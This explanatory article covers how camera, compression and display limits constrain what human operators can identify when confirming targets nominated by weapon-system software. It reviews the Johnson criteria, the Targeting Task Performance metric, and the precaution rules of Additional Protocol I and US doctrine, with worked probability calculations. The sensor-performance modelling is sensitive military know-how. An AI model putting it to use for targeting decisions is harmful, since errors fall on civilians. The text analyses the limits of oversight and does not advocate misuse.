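# Sensor and video-link limits on what operators can identify when confirming a machine's target

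## What is a confirming operator asked to identify, and from what?

In some weapon systems, software and a person share the choice of a target. The software searches data from a camera or another sensor and marks an object or a person as a possible target, which is called a nomination. A human operator then looks at the marked spot and accepts or rejects the nomination, which is called confirmation. The operator is seldom within sight of the target and works from the feed, the video as it appears on the screen after compression and transmission. The feed often comes from a drone, and often from an infrared camera that works at night.

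Engineers have studied the visual part of this job since the 1950s, decades before software began nominating targets. They have measured how well soldiers tell one vehicle from another through night-vision devices and built models that predict success from the properties of the equipment. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) set out one such model for the US Army in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*. The model's observer is a soldier looking through a sight. A confirming operator does the same visual task, but the camera's image reaches them over a data link.

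### From the scene to the screen

Suppose a drone is circling five kilometres from a parked vehicle and its software nominates the vehicle. The operator sees the vehicle through a camera that records light or heat. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), with near infrared just beyond red and short-wave infrared beyond that. In these bands the camera mostly records reflected sunlight, moonlight or starlight. Mid-wave infrared cameras (3 to 5 microns) and long-wave ones (8 to 12 microns) record the heat that objects give off, so they need no illumination. They show temperature instead of colour, so a painted marking as warm as the metal around it may not appear. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs note that most people find images harder to interpret as the wavelength increases, and that untrained observers find thermal images very difficult.

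Contrast is the difference in brightness, or in temperature for a thermal camera, between the target and its surroundings. The air between the target and the camera reduces contrast before it reaches the camera, and the loss grows with distance. If each kilometre of air passed 80 percent of the contrast, about a third would remain after five kilometres. Haze that scatters sunlight into the camera reduces it further.

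The detail a camera can record depends on how much of the scene each detector covers. One worked example in Vollmerhausen and Jacobs uses an infrared-type array of 640 by 480 detectors, each covering 0.067 milliradians. A milliradian is the angle that one metre spans at one kilometre, so at five kilometres each detector covers about 33 centimetres of the scene. Each detector supplies one pixel, a single brightness value, so a vehicle three metres across spans about nine pixels. Engineers usually count detail in cycles, each made up of one dark and one light bar of a test pattern. A cycle takes at least two pixels to show, so at most four and a half cycles fit across the vehicle.

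The field of view, the part of the scene that fits in the picture, is about 215 metres wide at that distance. Zooming out shows more of the surroundings but puts fewer pixels on the vehicle. In the search experiments that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe, observers looked for likely places in a wide field of view, then switched to a narrow one for a closer look. They typically did this three times before they found a target, even with a good camera and many targets present.

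Nine pixels is the best case, because the camera also adds blur and noise. Blur spreads light from one point of the scene over its neighbours. The lens causes some of it by diffraction, and each detector causes more by averaging all the light that falls on it. For the example camera, the lens, detectors and display together preserve about a third of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 1.25 metres at five kilometres. They preserve 2 percent in the finest pattern the detectors can register, which repeats every 67 centimetres. To see that pattern through the camera, an observer would need bars with 42 percent contrast. At the same magnification without blur or noise, less than 1 percent would be enough.

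Noise is random variation in the pixel values. The signal grows in proportion to the light the detector catches, but the noise grows only with the square root of that light, so cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs illustrate the effect of noise with thermal images of a tank. After a drive, the tank's engine and road wheels are hot and stand out clearly. Once the tank has cooled, the operator has to turn up the gain to see it, which also amplifies the detector noise, and in the last image the noise hides the tank.

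Onboard software then adjusts the picture's brightness, may sharpen edges, and maps the detectors' wide range of values onto the fewer grey levels of ordinary video, so two slightly different shades can become one. An encoder compresses the video to fit the bit rate, the amount of video data the link carries per second, largely by discarding fine, faint detail. The radio or satellite link can lose parts of the stream. At the receiving end, a decoder rebuilds the picture and may fill gaps by repeating or patching in older material. Every step adds to the latency, the time between an event in the scene and its appearance on the screen.

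If the nominating software runs on the aircraft, it can use the picture before compression. The operator then has to check the nomination with a poorer picture than the software used.

After the video is decoded, the screen and the eye further limit what the operator can see. Sunlight reflecting off the screen and bad brightness settings both lower contrast at every level of detail. The eye also distinguishes fewer shades of grey on a dim display. Dim displays are common because military pilots flying at night without goggles turn their instruments down to keep their eyes adapted to the dark. Enlarging the picture helps an eye that cannot make out small things, but it only makes the nine pixels bigger. Sharpening can bring out faint detail only if that detail is still in the decoded video.

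### Three meanings of seeing a target

Military engineers grade what an observer can do with such a picture. Detection means seeing that a possible target is there. Recognition means telling its class, such as tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier. Identification means telling which member of the class it is, such as a T-72 rather than a T-62, both of which are Russian tanks. An observer who mistakes a T-72 for an American Sheridan is scored as having recognised it, because both are tanks, but not as having identified it.

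None of these tasks has a fixed difficulty. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs call every such judgement a comparison, and say that nobody can say at what range a given sensor lets a soldier identify a T-72, because the range depends on the confusion set, the group of objects the observer has to tell apart. Their example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq used T-72s and Egypt, an ally of the United States, owned both T-62s and American M60s. A soldier could tell an Iraqi T-72 from an Egyptian M60 at a longer range than from an Egyptian T-62, which looks much more like a T-72. Background clutter that resembles the target can also change the range at which observers find it by a factor of four.

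Often the hard part for a confirming operator is telling a military vehicle from a civilian one, or a person with a rifle from a person with a tool. Performance tables for tanks do not cover these distinctions, although the method behind the tables still applies.

### What the law requires the operator to know

The legal question is whether the object or person is a lawful target, and even a perfect identification in the engineers' sense may not answer it. The main treaty text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. Article 51 protects civilians except while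 they take a direct part in hostilities.

An enemy T-72 meets the test by its nature, so identifying the tank nearly settles whether it meets the test. For a pickup truck, what counts is its use, and an operator could name its make and year and still not know whether it carries fighters or a family. American targeting doctrine also goes by function. According to Aftergood (2016), in *Target Development*, a Pentagon manual defines a target as something "that performs a function for the adversary". Even a sharp image often doesn't show that function in a single frame.

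The phrase "positive identification" can obscure this difference. The glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for US forces, defines it as identification from observed characteristics of the target. The means it lists include visual recognition, electronic systems that pick up emissions, identification friend-or-foe systems and other "physics-based identification techniques". The definition covers what a thing physically is and does not mention legal status. "Combat identification" is closer to the decision to engage, because it means characterising an object accurately enough to support that decision. The instruction leaves each regional or functional command to set its own procedures and requirements for positive identification, so a record that the operator "had positive identification" is hard to interpret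 without knowing what that command required.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military and not civilian. This plausibly includes an operator whose acceptance releases the weapon. The article also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for sites such as houses, schools and places of worship.

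Algeria's declaration on joining the Protocol, which WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) reproduces, limits "feasible" to what can be done in the circumstances with the information and means available at the time. How much doubt is acceptable is open to dispute. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, writes that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires a reasonable level of certainty, and quotes the Red Cross commentary of 1987, under which even slight doubt obliges those planning an attack to call for more information.

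By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*; the United States had signed but never ratified it, and Israel had not signed. American policy has nevertheless moved towards the treaty's rule. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* reports that the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in 2023, and commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, which the Pentagon's General Counsel describes in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. According to a companion post from the Lieber Institute, the manual allows attackers to proceed "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith and take feasible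 precautions to verify the target. That is a looser standard than the commentary's, so an operator with an ambiguous picture might be free to accept the nomination under the manual but have to hold fire under the commentary.

### The performance ceiling

Whatever standard of certainty an operator must meet, the video feed limits how far looking at it can help. Every feed has a performance ceiling, the highest accuracy that any observer could reach from it without other information. This ceiling exists because nobody can tell two different objects apart from the picture alone if they look the same on the screen. Attention, training and time can bring an operator up to the ceiling by helping them use the differences that the picture contains, but cannot restore differences that the lens, encoder or screen has removed.

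Voss gives the example of an image that might show either a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. Suppose an operator judges 100 such images, half of each vehicle (the numbers here are invented). In 60 of them, the feed shows a detail that identifies the vehicle, and in the other 40 the two look alike. A perfect observer would get the 60 right and, by guessing, about half of the 40. That makes 80, which is the most anyone can expect. A tired or hurried observer would get fewer.

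Now suppose the software is usually right, and only 10 of its 100 nominations are vans. If the deciding detail shows up equally often for both kinds of vehicle, an operator who accepts every unclear case catches about six of the vans and lets four through. The operator is then right about 96 times, but would have been right 90 times by accepting every nomination without looking. So a high rate of correct decisions does not by itself show that confirmation improves on the machine's accuracy.

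Real observers also fall short of the ceiling. In Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's experiments, groups of about twenty trained observers levelled off at 90 percent correct, even on close, clear images. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs could not trace the remaining errors to image quality, training or apparent lack of motivation, and they did not know whether the same rate holds in the field. Better training and more careful procedures may reduce these errors, but they do not help an operator distinguish a missile vehicle from a van that looks like one.

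The best reply to the ceiling argument is that operators seldom have to decide from one picture alone. A drone can fly closer or film from another side, which produces a new feed with a higher ceiling. Voss describes how a blurry image could lead to a request for electronic intelligence. If emissions from the same spot match a known military radar, the identification becomes much stronger. Hours of earlier observation can show who loaded the vehicle and where it came from. This helps establish how the vehicle is used, which matters legally and may not be clear from a sharp still image. Some of that behaviour is visible even at low resolution.

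This reply is correct, and it changes what a reviewer has to check. Where a radar match or a morning's surveillance settles the question, the confirmation rests on that evidence, so the reviewer has to examine its quality, its age and whether the operator had it at the time. Each source has its own weaknesses. An intercepted conversation, as Voss points out, at best conveys what the speaker believes. It also matters whether the other evidence is independent of the nomination. If the software marked the vehicle because of an intercepted signal, and the operator accepts the unclear picture because of the same signal, the signal has been counted twice and nobody has checked it.

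## How many pixels does a person need, according to the Johnson criteria?

The most widely used rule for how much detail an observer needs goes back to John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Under the later form of the Johnson criteria, an observer needs about six pixels across a vehicle for a 50% chance of recognising it as a tank or a truck, and about twelve for the same chance of identifying the model. A 90% chance requires almost twice as many pixels, and even that assumes a clean picture with good contrast.

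### Johnson's experiment

In the 1950s the Army was developing image intensifiers, devices that amplify faint light such as starlight, and it needed a way to judge how well soldiers would see through them. Analysing every view of every target separately was slow, so Johnson wanted a test pattern that could stand in for the targets.

*Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes Johnson's procedure. In a laboratory, trained observers looked through an image intensifier at targets, which were scale models according to Vollmerhausen and Jacobs. Johnson moved a target away until the observer could barely detect it. He then placed a chart of dark and light bars in the same view, at the target's range and contrast, and made the bars finer until the observer could barely make them out. He counted how many line pairs of that pattern fitted across the target's smallest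 dimension, usually a vehicle's height or a standing man's width. He repeated this for orientation (seeing which way the target faces), recognition and identification.

The method was useful because the bars matched the target's contrast. A dimmer scene or a poorer device makes both harder to see, so the count stays about the same. An engineer could measure the finest bars visible through a new device and calculate how far away a soldier would recognise a truck, without needing a real truck for the test.

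Johnson presented his results at a symposium in October 1958. They covered nine targets seen from the side. The table gives his averages, the targets that needed the least and the most detail, and the values the Army later adopted for a different measure of size.

| Task | Line pairs across smallest dimension, 1958 | Range over the nine targets | Later value, cycles across square root of area |
|---|---|---|---|
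| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 0.75 (three tanks) to 1.5 (standing soldier) | 0.75 |
| Orientation | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 1.2 (three tanks) to 1.8 (standing soldier) | none |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.3 (Stalin tank) to 4.8 (105 mm howitzer) | 3.0 |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 5.0 (half-track) to 8.0 (truck, standing soldier) | 6.0 |

For detection, the soldier needed 50% more detail than the average target, well outside the stated spread. Donohue also found that Johnson's 1958 paper did not define the four tasks, publish the individual readings or describe the observers, so nobody can work out how much the observers disagreed.

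None of this mattered much while the numbers were a rough guide inside one laboratory. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in the Sandia National Laboratories review *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, write that nobody at first expected other organisations to use them. But demand for such a rule was strong. Wiseman (1992), Johnson's immediate superior, writes in *Birth and evolution of visionics* that computer models that grew out of this work had spread widely by the mid-1970s.

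The later values came from the Army's work on thermal cameras. Early thermal cameras scanned the scene in horizontal lines, and the Army's model ignored vertical detail. According to *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001), John D'Agostino replaced the target's smallest dimension with the square root of its visible area once cameras recorded similar detail in both directions. The laboratory then adjusted the required cycles to fit its field data. Seen from the side, a boxy vehicle 4.5 metres long and 2 metres high has an area of nine square metres, so it counts as three metres in size.

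### From cycles to a probability

In a 1974 paper, Johnson and his colleague Walter Lawson extended the method to thermal cameras, lowered the recognition value from 4 to 3, and stated that the values were averages for a 50 percent probability of success. Engineers now call the value for each task N50.

To predict success with more or less detail than that, the Army used results from field exercises. Ratches and colleagues describe how the modellers drew one curve freehand through the data and used it for every task, sliding it sideways so that it passed through 50 percent at the right number of cycles. An equation later replaced the drawing:

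P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50)

P is the probability of success, and N is the number of cycles the observer can resolve across the target. When N equals N50, P is one half, whatever the value of E. The exponent E makes the curve steep on either side of that point, so P rises to 94 percent when N is twice N50 and falls to 11 percent when N is half of N50.

Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, calculates that 90 percent success requires 1.75 times N50. Other published versions of the curve use a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 3.73 the multiple hardly changes, but with 1.73 it rises to 3.56.

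P is an average over a group of observers and a variety of targets. Ratches and colleagues state that the model does not predict the chance of telling one specific vehicle from others. The curve also does not allow for lucky guesses. It falls to zero as the detail disappears, but an operator choosing between two equally likely vehicles would still be right half the time with a blank screen. The TTP metric, which replaced the criteria in Army models, corrects for guessing.

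### The example camera at five kilometres

At five kilometres, the example camera puts nine pixels, or at most 4.5 cycles, across a three-metre vehicle. For recognition, N50 is 3, so the ratio is 1.5, E is 3.75, and the curve gives a probability of 0.82. For identification, N50 is 6, so the ratio is 0.75, E is about 3.2, and the probability is 0.28. Observers should therefore usually be able to tell a tank from a truck, but would name the right model little more than a quarter of the time.

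Both figures are upper bounds on what the method predicts for this camera, because the pixel count doesn't account for blur, noise or the air between the camera and the target. The camera's finest pattern requires 42 percent contrast, and many targets have less. If the contrast is so low that the finest visible bars repeat every 1.25 metres, only 2.4 cycles fit across the vehicle, even though it still covers nine pixels. The probabilities then fall to 0.33 for recognition and 0.06 for identification.

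The result also depends on which set of values the analyst picks. If the analyst measures the boxy vehicle by its height of two metres, it gets only three cycles. The probability of recognition is then 0.28 with the 1958 value of 4 and 0.50 with the 1974 value of 3, compared with 0.82 with the later value and the square root of area. The camera and the picture are the same in all three calculations. The later pair is better supported for a modern thermal camera because the Army fitted it to tests of such cameras, but readers cannot interpret any predicted probability unless they know the N50 and the measure of size used to calculate it.

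### How a 50 percent figure becomes a "range"

The same calculation can turn a pixel count into a distance. The example camera puts six pixels on the three-metre vehicle at 7.5 kilometres, so a sales sheet could list that distance as the camera's recognition range. The table compares such ranges with the distances for 90 percent success, again ignoring blur, noise and atmospheric effects.

| Task | Pixels for 50% success | Distance | Pixels for 90% success | Distance |
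|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.5 | 30 km | 2.6 | 17 km |
| Recognition | 6 | 7.5 km | 10.5 | 4.3 km |
| Identification | 12 | 3.7 km | 21 | 2.1 km |

At a quoted "identification range" of 3.7 km, the criteria predict that observers will identify only half of the vehicles correctly, though a buyer may well assume that identification works up to that distance and then stops. The detection figure is even odder, because it assumes that observers can detect a vehicle that covers one and a half pixels and would have to stand out from its surroundings through 30 kilometres of air.

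A summary of the result can easily leave out the probability. *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition* (Das and Singh, 2019) uses the Johnson curve to calculate how the probability of recognising a tank through a thermal camera falls with distance. It concludes that an average device can recognise a tank at around 3,500 metres in good weather and 2,000 metres in poor weather, but gives no probability for either figure. Kintronics' *Detection, Recognition, Identification*, a camera seller's guide for buyers, uses the number of pixels required for each task to determine a camera's "working distance".

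Sjaardema and colleagues complain of a similar shortcut in security system design, where people remember that detection takes four pixels on the target but forget the conditions. The rule probably comes from Johnson's figure of one line pair for detection, which takes two pixels in each direction, or four in total. It omits that Johnson's figure is for a 50 percent chance of detection and was obtained under laboratory conditions.

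### What the count leaves out

The criteria reduce a picture to the finest bar pattern that an observer can see at the target's contrast. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs consider this the basic flaw. Two cameras can have the same finest visible pattern even though one preserves much more contrast in coarser details, such as the outline of a turret, and the criteria predict the same success with both. They also predict no benefit from sharpening that strengthens visible details without revealing finer ones. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs think the method sometimes works because a camera that resolves finer patterns usually has better contrast at every level of detail.

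Noise causes a related error. Johnson's targets had high contrast, so blur was what limited his observers. When Frederick Rosell later ran experiments with noisy images, observers needed more cycles for the same task, and the Army's model increasingly overstated performance as noise rose. Ratches and colleagues add that, if Rosell's data are right, the model also overstates performance in bad weather and battlefield smoke. The Army had to impose a minimum contrast of 2 percent in its war game because the model would otherwise have let simulated soldiers identify targets at 0.2 percent.

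Digital cameras complicate the prediction further because their detectors sample the scene at fixed points, so pixel spacing can limit the finest pattern they resolve, whatever the quality of the lens. Army modellers therefore excluded all detail finer than two pixels per cycle, as in the calculation above. Later experiments showed that this cutoff usually made predictions too pessimistic, because the picture retains some useful information beyond it. But a visible pixel grid on the display made identification markedly worse, which a count of cycles does not account for, so predictions can also be too optimistic.

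Clutter matters most for detection. In experiments Donohue describes, David Schmieder and colleagues measured clutter by dividing a scene into squares about twice as high as the target and averaging the variation in brightness within them. For a 50 percent chance of detecting the target, observers needed half a cycle with little clutter, one cycle with moderate clutter, which matches Johnson's value, and two and a half with heavy clutter. A 90 percent chance in heavy clutter required an estimated seven cycles, more than the standard value for identifying a vehicle. A marker on the screen spares a confirming operator much of the search, but the operator still has to decide whether the marked patch is a vehicle or a rock, and similar-looking rocks nearby make that harder.

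The direction of view matters particularly for drones. Johnson's table covers side views, in which the outline reveals a lot. From above, most vehicles are rough rectangles, so observers must rely on smaller details inside the outline. Leachtenauer reviews experiments with vertical views in which observers needed about 30 scan lines across the smallest dimension to identify tanks, and at least 45 for trucks and engineering equipment. These figures are for high rates of success, not 50 percent, and a scan line is only roughly equivalent to a pixel. By these figures, the example camera, looking straight down at a tank three metres wide, would still have to be within about 1.5 kilometres for an observer to identify it.

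Some vehicles are also harder to tell apart than others. Leachtenauer analysed two experiments in which observers identified twelve military vehicles from eight directions, using images blurred to imitate distance. In infrared, 50 percent success took 8.9 cycles in one experiment and 11.5 in the other, well above the standard 6. In visible light it took 7.5. The Soviet T-55 tank needed 18 cycles even in visible light, while at 6.7 cycles observers still identified the American M109 howitzer and M113 personnel carrier well over 50 percent of the time. Leachtenauer's explanation is that observers need to resolve the features that distinguish one vehicle from another, and the size of those features has no fixed relation to the size of the vehicle.

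If N50 is 11.5 instead of 6, the distance at which the example camera gives a 50 percent chance of identification drops from 3.7 to 1.9 kilometres. The standard value of 6 is a poor guide when the target is likely to be one of several similar tanks.

Individual observers' scores in the same experiments also varied, spreading over about 25 percentage points, for example from 40 to 65 percent correct. Sjaardema and colleagues found that models of target acquisition rarely include such differences and that no study had fully measured them. In one analysis they cite, real observers varied much more than simulated observers who differed only by chance. In another study, soldiers tended to respond early while civilians waited until they were certain.

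The instructions given to observers can have a similar effect. According to Ratches and colleagues, observers in the Army's experiments answered only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely rare. An operator who has to accept or reject a nomination within seconds is doing a different task, and the N50 values do not show how many false nominations that operator would accept.

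### How accurate are the predictions?

Donohue wrote the 1991 review to check the Electro-Optical Tactical Decision Aids, software that forecast sensor ranges for American pilots. The forecasts had to be accurate to within 20 percent. Donohue judged that the Johnson criteria were highly unlikely to meet this requirement without significant modification, and noted that Johnson had not verified them on real targets in the field. A table in the review lists possible errors in the detail needed for detection: 25 percent from averaging over targets, 100 percent from partly trained observers, 200 percent from the characteristics of the target, and 250 percent each from heavy clutter and limited time. The clutter figure should be 150 percent, because it rests on Schmieder's experiments, in which observers needed two and a half times as many cycles in heavy clutter. Donohue gives no derivation for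 the figures on time and training, so they are best read as rough estimates.

Ratches and colleagues, who worked at the laboratory that built the Army's model, report that field results for scanning thermal cameras fell within about 20 percent of the predicted range. Their figure applies to groups of observers and a generic mix of vehicles, where easy and hard cases offset each other. Donohue, who thought such accuracy unattainable, was asking about particular targets, backgrounds and pilots.

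A 1998 report cited by Sjaardema and colleagues supports Donohue's doubts about individual cases. It compared N50 values for detection across many tests with different targets, backgrounds, observers and time limits. The values ranged from 0.75 to 4.1 cycles in 24 infrared tests, with an average of 1.8, and from 0.72 to 11.7 cycles in eight visible-light tests, with an average of 4.6. The standard detection value of 0.75 is close to the lowest result in both groups, so observers in most of the tests needed more detail than the criteria specify, often several times more.

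Even a 20 percent error in range has a large effect near the middle of the curve. At the distance where the model predicts 50 percent success, observers succeed 33 percent of the time if the true 50 percent distance is a fifth shorter, and 66 percent of the time if it is a fifth longer. The model is still good enough for choosing between two cameras, a use Ratches and colleagues recommend, because much of the error affects both alike. Its predictions are much weaker evidence that an operator could identify a particular vehicle from a particular feed.

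## What replaced the Johnson criteria?

In 2004 the US Army's night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir published a successor to the Johnson criteria, the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric. It is about as easy to apply, because an engineer still calculates one number for a camera, multiplies it by the size of the target and divides by the distance. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) calls the Johnson criteria fundamentally flawed because Johnson's number reflects only the finest visible pattern. The TTP metric adds up the contrast that an observer can see at every level of detail.

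### Building the metric

The calculation starts with how much contrast the naked eye needs to see a pattern. Experimenters show an observer two fields, one blank and one with faint stripes that shade smoothly from dark to light, and ask which one has the stripes. The eye's threshold for stripes of a given width is the contrast at which the observer is right 75 percent of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. Most people need the least contrast for stripes of medium width, somewhat more for very wide stripes, and far more for very narrow ones. On a dim screen, they need more contrast at every width.

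A camera raises these thresholds. If blur leaves only a third of the contrast in a pattern, the scene has to supply three times as much before the eye can see it, and noise adds to the requirement:

threshold through the camera = (eye's threshold / share of contrast preserved) × √(1 + (169.6 × noise / screen brightness)²)

Only noise about as coarse as the pattern counts, because fine grain hides fine bars much better than broad ones. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs obtained the constant 169.6 from an experiment in which three people viewed bar charts through image intensifiers, and they use it for every type of camera.

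When the example camera views a pattern that repeats every 1.25 metres from five kilometres away, the operator needs 0.36 percent contrast on the screen to see it. The camera preserves 33 percent of the pattern's contrast and adds almost no noise, so the pattern needs about 1.1 percent contrast in the scene.

The next step compares the thresholds with the target. Suppose the target's contrast is 10 percent by the time its light or heat reaches the camera. That is about nine times the threshold for the 1.25-metre pattern. The TTP metric takes the square root of this ratio, which is three, and adds up such square roots for all the patterns in which the target's contrast exceeds the threshold:

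TTP = ∫ √(C / T(f)) df

C is the target's contrast at the camera, f is the fineness of the pattern in cycles per milliradian, and T(f) is the threshold contrast for seeing that pattern through the camera. Because of the square root, quadrupling the contrast only doubles a pattern's contribution, so extra contrast matters more just above the threshold than far above it. If every visible pattern contributed one, however clearly it stood out, the sum would be Johnson's number.

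Multiplying by the target's size and dividing by the distance gives V, the TTP value on the target. Size again means the square root of the visible area. For a camera that resolves more detail in one direction than in the other, the analyst calculates both values and takes their geometric mean. A curve then turns V into a probability:

P = (V/V50)^E / (1 + (V/V50)^E), where E = 1.51 + 0.24(V/V50)

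V50 is the value at which observers succeed half the time, after correcting for lucky guesses, so P is 0.50 there. At half of V50, the exponent E is 1.63 and P is 0.24. At twice V50, E is 1.99 and P is 0.80.

This curve is flatter than Johnson's, which reaches 94 percent at twice N50. For a 90 percent chance of success, V must be about 2.75 times V50. Even if the air did not reduce contrast, an observer would have to be at little more than a third of the distance that gives a 50 percent chance.

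### How much contrast matters

The two methods can give very different results for the same picture. Suppose a three-metre vehicle stands five kilometres from the example camera, and its contrast with its surroundings is 30 percent. In perfectly clear air, the contrast at the camera would still be 30 percent. If each kilometre of air transmits 80 percent of the contrast, it falls to about 10 percent at the camera. The table uses the thresholds that Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculated for this camera, and the task is to identify which of a particular set of twelve vehicles it is.

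| Contrast at the camera | Johnson cycles on target | Probability, Johnson (N50 = 7.8) | TTP value on target | Probability, TTP (V50 = 23.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.14 | 23 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.10 | 13 | 0.27 |

Losing two thirds of the contrast barely changes the Johnson count, because the finest visible pattern becomes only slightly coarser. But it cuts the TTP value by almost half, because every pattern becomes fainter. An operator looking through haze at a vehicle that still covers nine pixels has a much poorer picture than the pixel count suggests.

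The TTP metric also predicts far more success than the Johnson criteria in both rows. That fits with how the criteria are known to underestimate performance with digital cameras when the analyst excludes detail finer than two pixels per cycle. Experiments are needed to determine whether the higher figures are right.

### What the soldiers could identify

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs tested both methods with thermal images of twelve tracked military vehicles, each seen from twelve directions. They degraded the clean images by computer, using four shapes of blur. They also varied the noise from none to enough to hide the vehicle, and the contrast from 20.5 percent down to about 2 percent. About 15 soldiers took part in a typical experiment. All had used thermal imagers before, and each had to name at least 95 percent of the vehicles correctly in a preliminary test. The researchers averaged the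 soldiers' scores over groups of 24 images with the same degradation.

The TTP predictions differed from these averages by 0.046 in probability on average and by 0.21 at most, and accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the scores. The Johnson predictions were off by 0.10 on average and by 0.32 at most, and accounted for 72 percent. Many pictures with different blur and noise had the same Johnson value of 10.5 cycles, so the soldiers' differing scores for them form a vertical line on the plot. Lifting the two-pixel limit reduced the average Johnson error only slightly, to 0.096.

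Some of the TTP metric's accuracy comes from fitting, because Vollmerhausen and Jacobs developed it with identification experiments of this kind. Their appendix uses a slightly different curve from the one above, but both reach 50 percent at almost the same value.

A recognition experiment is a better check. Soldiers had to tell tracked armoured vehicles, wheeled armoured vehicles and trucks apart in images from a simulated camera with 256 by 256 detectors, at distances from 0.43 to 2.15 kilometres. The researchers converted V50 from a Johnson value from an earlier experiment instead of fitting it to the new scores, and the predictions still matched the soldiers' results closely.

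That experiment also varied how visible the pixels were on the screen, which the model accounts for by reducing the TTP value on the target. In a related identification experiment, the reduction was 3 percent when software enlarged the picture smoothly and 18 percent when it repeated each pixel to make bigger blocks. Observers sometimes leaned back from the screen because distance blurs the edges of the blocks and makes the vehicle easier to make out. In the identification experiments with simulated digital cameras, the Johnson predictions were consistently too low, whereas the TTP metric accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation.

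Another experiment shows that the number of pixels on a vehicle can be a poor guide to whether people can identify it. Fifteen soldiers identified vehicles in simulated images from a camera that lights the scene with a laser, which produces a coarse, very high-contrast grain called speckle. At five kilometres, with the same number of pixels on the vehicle in every image, the soldiers identified 81 percent of the vehicles without speckle and 26 percent with it, after correction for guesses and careless errors. Averaging eight speckled images raised the figure to 65 percent.

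The TTP metric's largest errors were on low-contrast images. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs reduced the contrast to 11 and 3.3 percent and sharpened half of the images. Sharpening raised the soldiers' success rate by about 20 percentage points, a gain that the metric predicted well and the Johnson criteria cannot predict. But for faint vehicles with little blur, the metric predicted too few correct answers overall.

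The researchers suspected that the choice of images had caused the error, so they ran a new experiment in which they swapped the heavy and light blur between the two groups of images. The error disappeared, so the originally lightly blurred group had probably contained views with more revealing features. "The target is not in the model," they write, because the model describes only the quality of the image. One view of a vehicle may show its gun and road wheels while another hides them, but the model predicts the same result for both.

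### Guesses and careless errors

With twelve vehicles to choose from, blind guessing succeeds 8 percent of the time, and with three classes it succeeds 33 percent of the time. The TTP method removes this share from the results:

corrected score = (observed score − chance) / (1 − chance)

If an operator has to choose between two equally likely vehicles and is right 75 percent of the time, the corrected score is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.50. This means the operator identified the vehicle from the picture in half of the cases and guessed in the other half.

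For a confirming operator, the level of chance depends on how often the software is right. In the earlier example of missile vehicles and vans, the operator was right 96 times out of 100, but would have been right 90 times by accepting every nomination without looking at the image. The corrected score is therefore (96 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 0.60, which equals the share of images that contained a deciding detail. Someone who saw only the 96 percent would think the images were much better than they were.

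The correction does not cover the careless errors that held the soldiers' average at 90 percent on clear images, even with prizes for the best scores. Some individuals did reach 100 percent, but Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found a similar average error rate in search, recognition and identification. Range models traditionally leave these errors out, which means that a predicted probability of 1.0 corresponds to about 0.9 in their laboratory. To predict the score of an ordinary group of observers, they put both effects back:

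expected score = chance + P × (0.9 − chance)

At twice V50, where P is 0.80, a group choosing among twelve vehicles would be right about 74 percent of the time. For a choice between two equally likely vehicles, the figure would be 82 percent, and guessing would account for 50 percentage points of it. A buyer who reads "80 percent probability of identification" in a specification needs to know whether it includes guesses, careless errors, both or neither.

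### V50 and the confusion set

V50 expresses how hard a task is. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give the following values, with the older Johnson values for comparison.

| Task | N50 (Johnson) | V50 (corrected for guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a vehicle in low clutter, thermal image | 0.75 | 2 |
| Detect a vehicle in moderate clutter, thermal image | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Tell a tank, a truck and an armoured personnel carrier apart | 3 | 14.5 |
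| Tell tracked armour, wheeled armour and trucks apart | 3.5 | 16.9 |
| Identify one of nine tracked military vehicles | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Identify one of twelve tracked military vehicles | 7.8 | 23.3 |

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs derive V50 from the Johnson value, N50, by multiplying it by 2.7 and then, for recognition and identification, by a factor that removes the effect of guessing. For three classes this factor is 1.79, so an N50 of 3 becomes a V50 of 14.5. Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004) report the same ratio of 2.7 for recognition and identification in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*. They explain that the Army wanted a conversion so that it could keep using its records of how hard it is to find targets in different terrain.

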